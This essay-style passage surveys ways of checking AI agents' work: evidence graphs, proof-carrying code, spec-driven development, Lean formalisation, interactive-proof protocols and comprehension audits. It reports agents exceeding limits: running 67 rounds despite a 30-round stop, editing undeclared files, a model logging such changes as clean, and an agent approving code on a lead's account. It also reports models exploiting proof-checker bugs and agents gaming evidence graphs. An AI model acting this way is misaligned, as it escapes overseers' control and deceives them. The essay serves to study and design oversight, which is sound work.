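An audit succeeds if it catches an important flaw or accepts a sound report. B_R, B_C and B_T are separate budgets for representation, checking and trust. Faith measures how accurately the graph reflects the report and its evidence, and τ is its lowest acceptable value. Suppose the checking budget is enough for one rerun or for opening five pieces of evidence. The rerun would use up the budget without exposing the mismatch, but a policy that starts with the checks that use the least budget would find it after opening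 four pieces.

Software could extract the graph from finished prose, the agent could write it alongside the report, or the agent's tools could record the evidence as they run. The tools' record is probably the hardest to fake, because the model doesn't write it. Auditors have to declare in advance what evidence they will accept and how much risk they will tolerate.

Qian and Ge's paper sets a research agenda and reports no experiment. It proposes a fair test that would compare outputs with and without graphs, using planted flaws, naturally occurring flaws and sound reports. The test would measure false alarms as well as detection.

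### An artifact that suits the task

Coding agents usually deliver a diff, often with tests, whatever the task. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that agents should choose what to show according to the task and the person. Someone who asked for a web page could judge its design from a screenshot. Someone who asked for a program to process data could read a short note on how it handles missing values. A similar note that the agent had selected refunds by order date would have exposed the mistake in the shop's refund total.

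Agents also make their diffs harder to review by writing too much code. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, their solutions are consistently longer than the reference solutions, so a reviewer has more to read even when the code works.

A convenient artifact may cover only part of the work. A picture of a web page doesn't show where the sign-up form sends a password, and a note on missing values may leave out the decision that mattered. Wang and colleagues ran no experiment and leave open how to compare artifacts and how much a user can read before their judgement suffers.

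### Proof-carrying code

The idea of making the producer supply the evidence is older than AI agents. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the computer scientist George Necula considered a computer that has to run a program from a stranger, such as a filter for incoming network data. The exchange has four steps:

1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may read only the incoming data and write only to its own memory.
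2. The stranger supplies the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The owner's computer works out, from the program and the policy, which logical statement the proof has to establish.
4. A small checker tests whether the proof establishes that statement. If it does, the program can run.

Finding a proof can be hard but checking one is usually quick, so most of the effort falls on the stranger. The owner doesn't have to trust the stranger or know how they found the proof. If someone alters the program on the way, either the proof no longer matches the program or the program still obeys the policy.

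*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) recommends the same division of labour for AI-produced research, with an untrusted system finding the result and a small trusted program checking it. A mistake by the untrusted system can then make a check fail, but it can't make a false statement pass.

The guarantee covers only the policy. A filter could obey every rule about memory and still discard the wrong data.

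### Specifications agreed before the work

Makers of coding tools now promote a looser version of this idea called *spec-driven development*, in which people and agents write a specification of what the software should do before an agent writes any code. The evidence that the code meets the specification is usually a set of tests instead of a proof. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) distinguishes three levels. A "spec-first" team uses the specification to guide the initial work, a "spec-anchored" team keeps it up to date alongside the code, and a "spec-as-source" team edits only the specification and has software generate the code from it.

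Microsoft's *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) urges teams to agree on a structured specification before letting agents build from it. GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro typically call for a specification, a plan or design, and a list of tasks, according to *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). Another tool, OpenSpec, has a command that compares the finished code with the requested change. Most of the evidence for the method comes from these companies and projects, which have a stake in it.

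A specification is most useful when a program can test the code against it. It might require, for example, that a list of ten items shown five to a page have items 6 to 10 on the second page. A test can check this after every change, including when an agent later deletes a condition that looked unnecessary. Zietsman argues that without a specification, an AI reviewer can only compare the code with itself. Using a model from another company makes the reviewer less likely to miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code, but neither model has a description of what the customer wanted.

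Tests written by the agent don't solve this problem. If an agent takes "November refunds" to mean refunds on orders placed in November, its test will check for $175 and pass. Wang and colleagues point out that such tests are no longer independent evidence and give the user something else to check.

### How teams use specifications

Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 active public projects that use these tools. Most of the tool users they interviewed read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. Nearly all participants relied mainly on agent-written tests. In the public projects, 98.3% of specification files had a single recorded author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on specifications. People may have discussed the files elsewhere, but there is little sign that several people usually examine a specification before an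 agent acts on it.

Specifications also go out of date. If a specification gives a session timeout of 30 minutes and a later code change makes it 60, a check can show that the two differ but not which is right. One participant said their tool's command for this check worked about half the time.

One team that had used specifications for months reported that working from them used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) as direct prompting and took about twice as long. The team concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". Large systems also need a lot of supporting material. The project in *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) had about 40,000 lines of specifications and about 130,000 lines of scripts and tests to enforce its rules.

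An agreed limit works only if something enforces it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) studies a process for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The user approves each stage, and every task lists the files the agent may change. After each block of tasks, the coordinating agent compares the files with an earlier inventory and must stop if it finds a change to an unlisted file. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped work in only four of those 11.

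Most of the 11 undeclared changes came from the authors' own requests or from other software, so they are not evidence of widespread misbehaviour. The agents that did the individual tasks mostly kept to their lists. But the same model coordinated the work, ran the checks and judged the results, and Abdo and Brom found other undeclared changes that the model had recorded as clean.

Related studies they cite show how much enforcement matters. In one, agents told in a prompt to stop after 30 rounds sometimes continued, once for 67 rounds. In another, at a financial technology start-up, 263 code changes needed someone else's approval, but the only approval on 71 of them came from an agent using the technical lead's account.

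Written limits can still help. In a pilot with 76 pairs of scenarios, also cited by Abdo and Brom, an agent went beyond its task in 17% of runs without a statement of what it was authorised to do, and in none when the prompt ended with one.

### What a specification adds to a review

InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* describes a small experiment that its writer ran to test whether a specification helps people find errors. Five reviewers each examined two AI-written banking services, one with an approved specification and the other with only the code and a description of its public functions. One service departed from the specification in 11 places and the other in 10. Each service appeared in both conditions. Reviewers could not run the code or use AI.

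| | With the specification | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Departures found | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| Findings tied to a stated requirement | 81% | 0% |
| Average time | 48 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The specification barely changed the detection rate, but reviewers took much longer when they had it, finding about 7 departures an hour with it and 12 without. In 90 reviews by AI models, the detection rate was also almost the same, at 37.6% with the specification and 37.7% without.

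The benefit was that reviewers could say which requirement the code had broken, which makes a finding easier to hand to someone else for repair. Reviewers with only the code often could not tell whether a behaviour was intentional. Their 0% for citing requirements was inevitable, though, because they had none to cite.

With only five people, the experiment could easily miss a moderate improvement in detection. The article reports p = 0.043 for the differences in time and attribution, but an exact two-sided version of the same test can't produce a p-value below 0.0625 with five people.

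The result seems to conflict with Zietsman's, where tests based on the rules caught bugs that AI reviewers missed. One reason may be that banking rules are easy to guess. Most programmers know a transfer shouldn't create money, but few know the reserve fuel rule for jets. Zietsman's tests also ran the code, while the banking reviewers had to read it.

Writing a specification may improve the code before anyone reviews it. In related experiments by the same author, a weak model passed 23.8% of the time whether it was asked for code alone or for a specification and code in one prompt. The pass rate was 45% when it wrote the specification first and the code in a separate step, but that difference could be due to chance or to the extra step. On easier tasks, stronger models passed 59% of the time when they wrote code directly, 92% when they wrote a specification first, and 95% when they reasoned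 first without writing a specification. Most of the gain on these tasks seems to come from thinking before coding.

*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) reports that projects with better specifications had somewhat fewer bugs per thousand lines of code. The correlation was weak (−0.18), and it may arise because careful teams write both better specifications and better code.

### Formal proofs as a condition of publication

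In *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, Boldt (2026) argues that anyone who publishes mathematics obtained with AI should supply a formal version of it. This goes further than the Leiden Declaration, a widely endorsed set of norms from June 2026, which calls for formalisations where feasible and appropriate. OpenAI's October release would not have met Boldt's standard, because less than half of its main results were formalised. According to Eigner and colleagues, OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results "could have issues".

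The rule moves work from referees to authors. One objection is that it's unfair to authors who use AI, since other mathematicians don't have to formalise their proofs. Boldt replies that authors who use AI have done much less work, and that journals need protection from a flood of quickly produced papers. Boldt doesn't require authors to make their formalisations fit the conventions of Lean's shared library, because few people have the expertise to do so.

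A reader still has to compare the formal statement with the claim, which can be hard even when the statement is short. The checker can also be wrong. Boldt notes that AI models have found bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers that let them get defective proofs accepted. Checking a proof with a second, independently written kernel reduces this risk.

Because a formal proof may explain very little, Boldt would also require a human-written explanation, along with the prompts, the exact model version and any software that guided the model. OpenAI published the two-page prompt behind its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about networks, but didn't disclose which version of the model it used.

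### Answers that count only after a check

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang and colleagues let a model explain its answer at any length but give the explanation no weight by itself. Only a check that the person carries out counts as evidence, and the check must have a known chance of failing if the claim is false.

Suppose a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that Lee's two sessions must not overlap, before questioning the model. The organiser then draws a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. A failed check leads to rejection. Each passed check multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by 1/q̄, where

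q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

Here q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c is the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. The organiser accepts the schedule when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of approving a false claim.

If a schedule fails one of 100 requirements, checking one at random misses the failure 99% of the time. Even an organiser who never makes a mistake would need 299 random checks to bring the chance of approving the schedule below 5%, while checking every requirement would take only 100. Random checks work much better for the matrix product described earlier, because each one catches any error at least half the time, so five checks made without mistakes are enough.

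Human mistakes make long reviews less reliable. If the organiser performs each check correctly 99% of the time, a correct schedule is guaranteed only a 5% chance of being accepted after about 300 checks, because any mistake might lead to a wrong rejection. The organiser can also ask follow-up questions about suspicious entries, but the guarantee comes from the random checks. Zhang and colleagues tested a related procedure only with AI models in both roles, and whether it selected more accurate answers depended on the task and the models. Nobody has measured how well people carry out the protocol.

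### Structure that an agent can game

An agent that writes its own claims, links and records writes much of the evidence reviewers use to judge it. Qian and Ge distinguish accidental failures, such as incomplete evidence, from failures that arise when a system adapts to the check and from deliberate fabrication. If developers reward agents for thoroughly linked reports, training could favour links that pass an automatic check without supporting the claims. An agent could also fill a graph with 50 trivial but correct claims and give a doubtful comparison only one line. Readers might then trust the report more than they would plain prose, just as people placed more trust in displays that included checklists.

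One response is to keep the important parts of the review out of the agent's control. The conference organiser writes the list of requirements and picks which ones to check at random, so the model can't steer the review towards easy questions. Tools can record evidence directly, and ordinary software can enforce limits that an agent might ignore. Auditors can also plant false links to test whether their checks catch them, though Qian and Ge warn that catching conspicuous planted errors doesn't show that a system will catch ordinary omissions.

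### The wrong specification, met perfectly

A formal statement in Lean can differ from the claim its author had in mind, and Eigner and colleagues point out that this can happen with any tool that checks a translated claim. One of their test claims was that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x of at least 0, is 0.37. The true value is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is correct if 0.37 is rounded and wrong if it is exact. Their software tested both readings in Lean, which proved the rounded one and refuted the exact one. An agent could have tested only the rounded reading and reported a proof, although only the claim's author knew which reading was intended.

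They also cite a proof by Bastounis and colleagues that no algorithm can always detect an unfaithful translation into formal language, so they propose looking for mismatches in several ways and leaving the final decision to a person. The researcher finalizes the claims before any tool runs, and an AI translates each formal version back into ordinary language. An auditor can also change one assumption and run the check again. If the check still passes when the assumption should have mattered, the formal version probably never used it.

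These steps can catch many mistakes, but in Eigner and colleagues' system the same AI writes each tool's version of a claim and translates it back, so it could misread the claim the same way each time. Eigner and colleagues have tried the tools on only two claims and haven't yet run the full audit.

Correcting a short specification before an agent starts should take less work than correcting a large program afterwards, but this only helps if somebody reads the specification. One participant in the EPIC study doubted that anyone would want to read everything that agents produce.

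### Errors that no small check reveals

Dividing work into pieces can hide an error in how the pieces fit together. With the mismatched test splits, for example, both scores pass when a reviewer checks them separately. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes defects that inspections of individual artifacts had missed because each artifact was well formed on its own. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

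Qian and Ge's graph partly addresses this objection by recording which claims depend on each other, so a reviewer can check whether two scores are comparable as well as whether each is accurate. But this helps only with dependencies that somebody recorded. Testing the whole system can catch others, as testing a finished invoice would have caught the bug in the shop's discounts. A sensible rule would therefore require some checks of the complete result, even if small checks are easier.

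### Judgements that resist structure

Tests and proofs can't settle some important questions. Wang and colleagues point out that telling an investment agent to "be more conservative" means something different for a retiree than for a recent graduate. Judging whether an experiment was worth running, or whether a design will be easy to extend, can also depend on experience that nobody has written down.

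Most of these proposals have acknowledged limits. Qian and Ge accept that, for subjective claims, a graph may show where a judgement came from without certifying that it is right. Zhang and colleagues' protocol covers only statements that are definitely true or false. Zietsman would use specifications for everything that people can state precisely and reserve review for questions such as the overall structure of a program.

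This division could free people to spend more time on judgement, but it could do the opposite if an organisation counts completed checks and treats anything without a check as unimportant. A rule could avoid this by letting an agent flag a question for human judgement, with the main options and the reasons for its choice, instead of forcing it to invent a pass mark.

### Testing whether people understand the work

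Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, which test whether the people responsible for the work understand it. The audits are meant for AI companies, where agents write most of the code and human review is not keeping up. Independent auditors would choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns, and question the people behind it at short notice. A meeting might last up to 90 minutes, and participants could use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions.

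At least one participant must be able to explain each important aspect of the design, the software's behaviour and the process that produced it. For findings and analysis, they need to show familiarity and reasonable care. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands. After a failed audit, the company must pause any release that depends on the contribution until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures suspend that unit's authority to release anything.

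If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have about a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Random audits are better at revealing a widespread loss of understanding than at finding a single dangerous change that nobody understood.

Teams could cram for an audit, auditors could go easy on a company they depend on, and managers could blame individual engineers. To prevent this, Bodkin and colleagues propose short notice, independent oversight of the auditors and a ban on punishing participants. These precautions are reasonable, but nobody has piloted the audits, and Bodkin and colleagues call their own grading rules immature. Auditors also need enough expertise to recognise a fluent but empty answer, and few people outside the leading companies have it.

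Understanding doesn't guarantee correct work, either. A team could explain its program well and still miss a swapped pair of numbers that a test would catch. The two approaches conflict when a program has a complete specification and a valid formal proof but nobody has read the code. The program might be safe to use, yet its team could fail the audit. Bodkin and colleagues would still require human understanding until there is strong evidence that AI development is safe without it. That position is easier to defend for a new method of training models, where nobody can specify every dangerous outcome, than for a sorting routine.

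Requiring checkable work and auditing can support each other in most cases. Auditors would prepare by reading specifications, test results and records of decisions, so agents that deliver these would make audits easier. But an agent can write a convincing reason for a decision that no person considered, so auditors would also have to ask the team what it understood when it approved the work.
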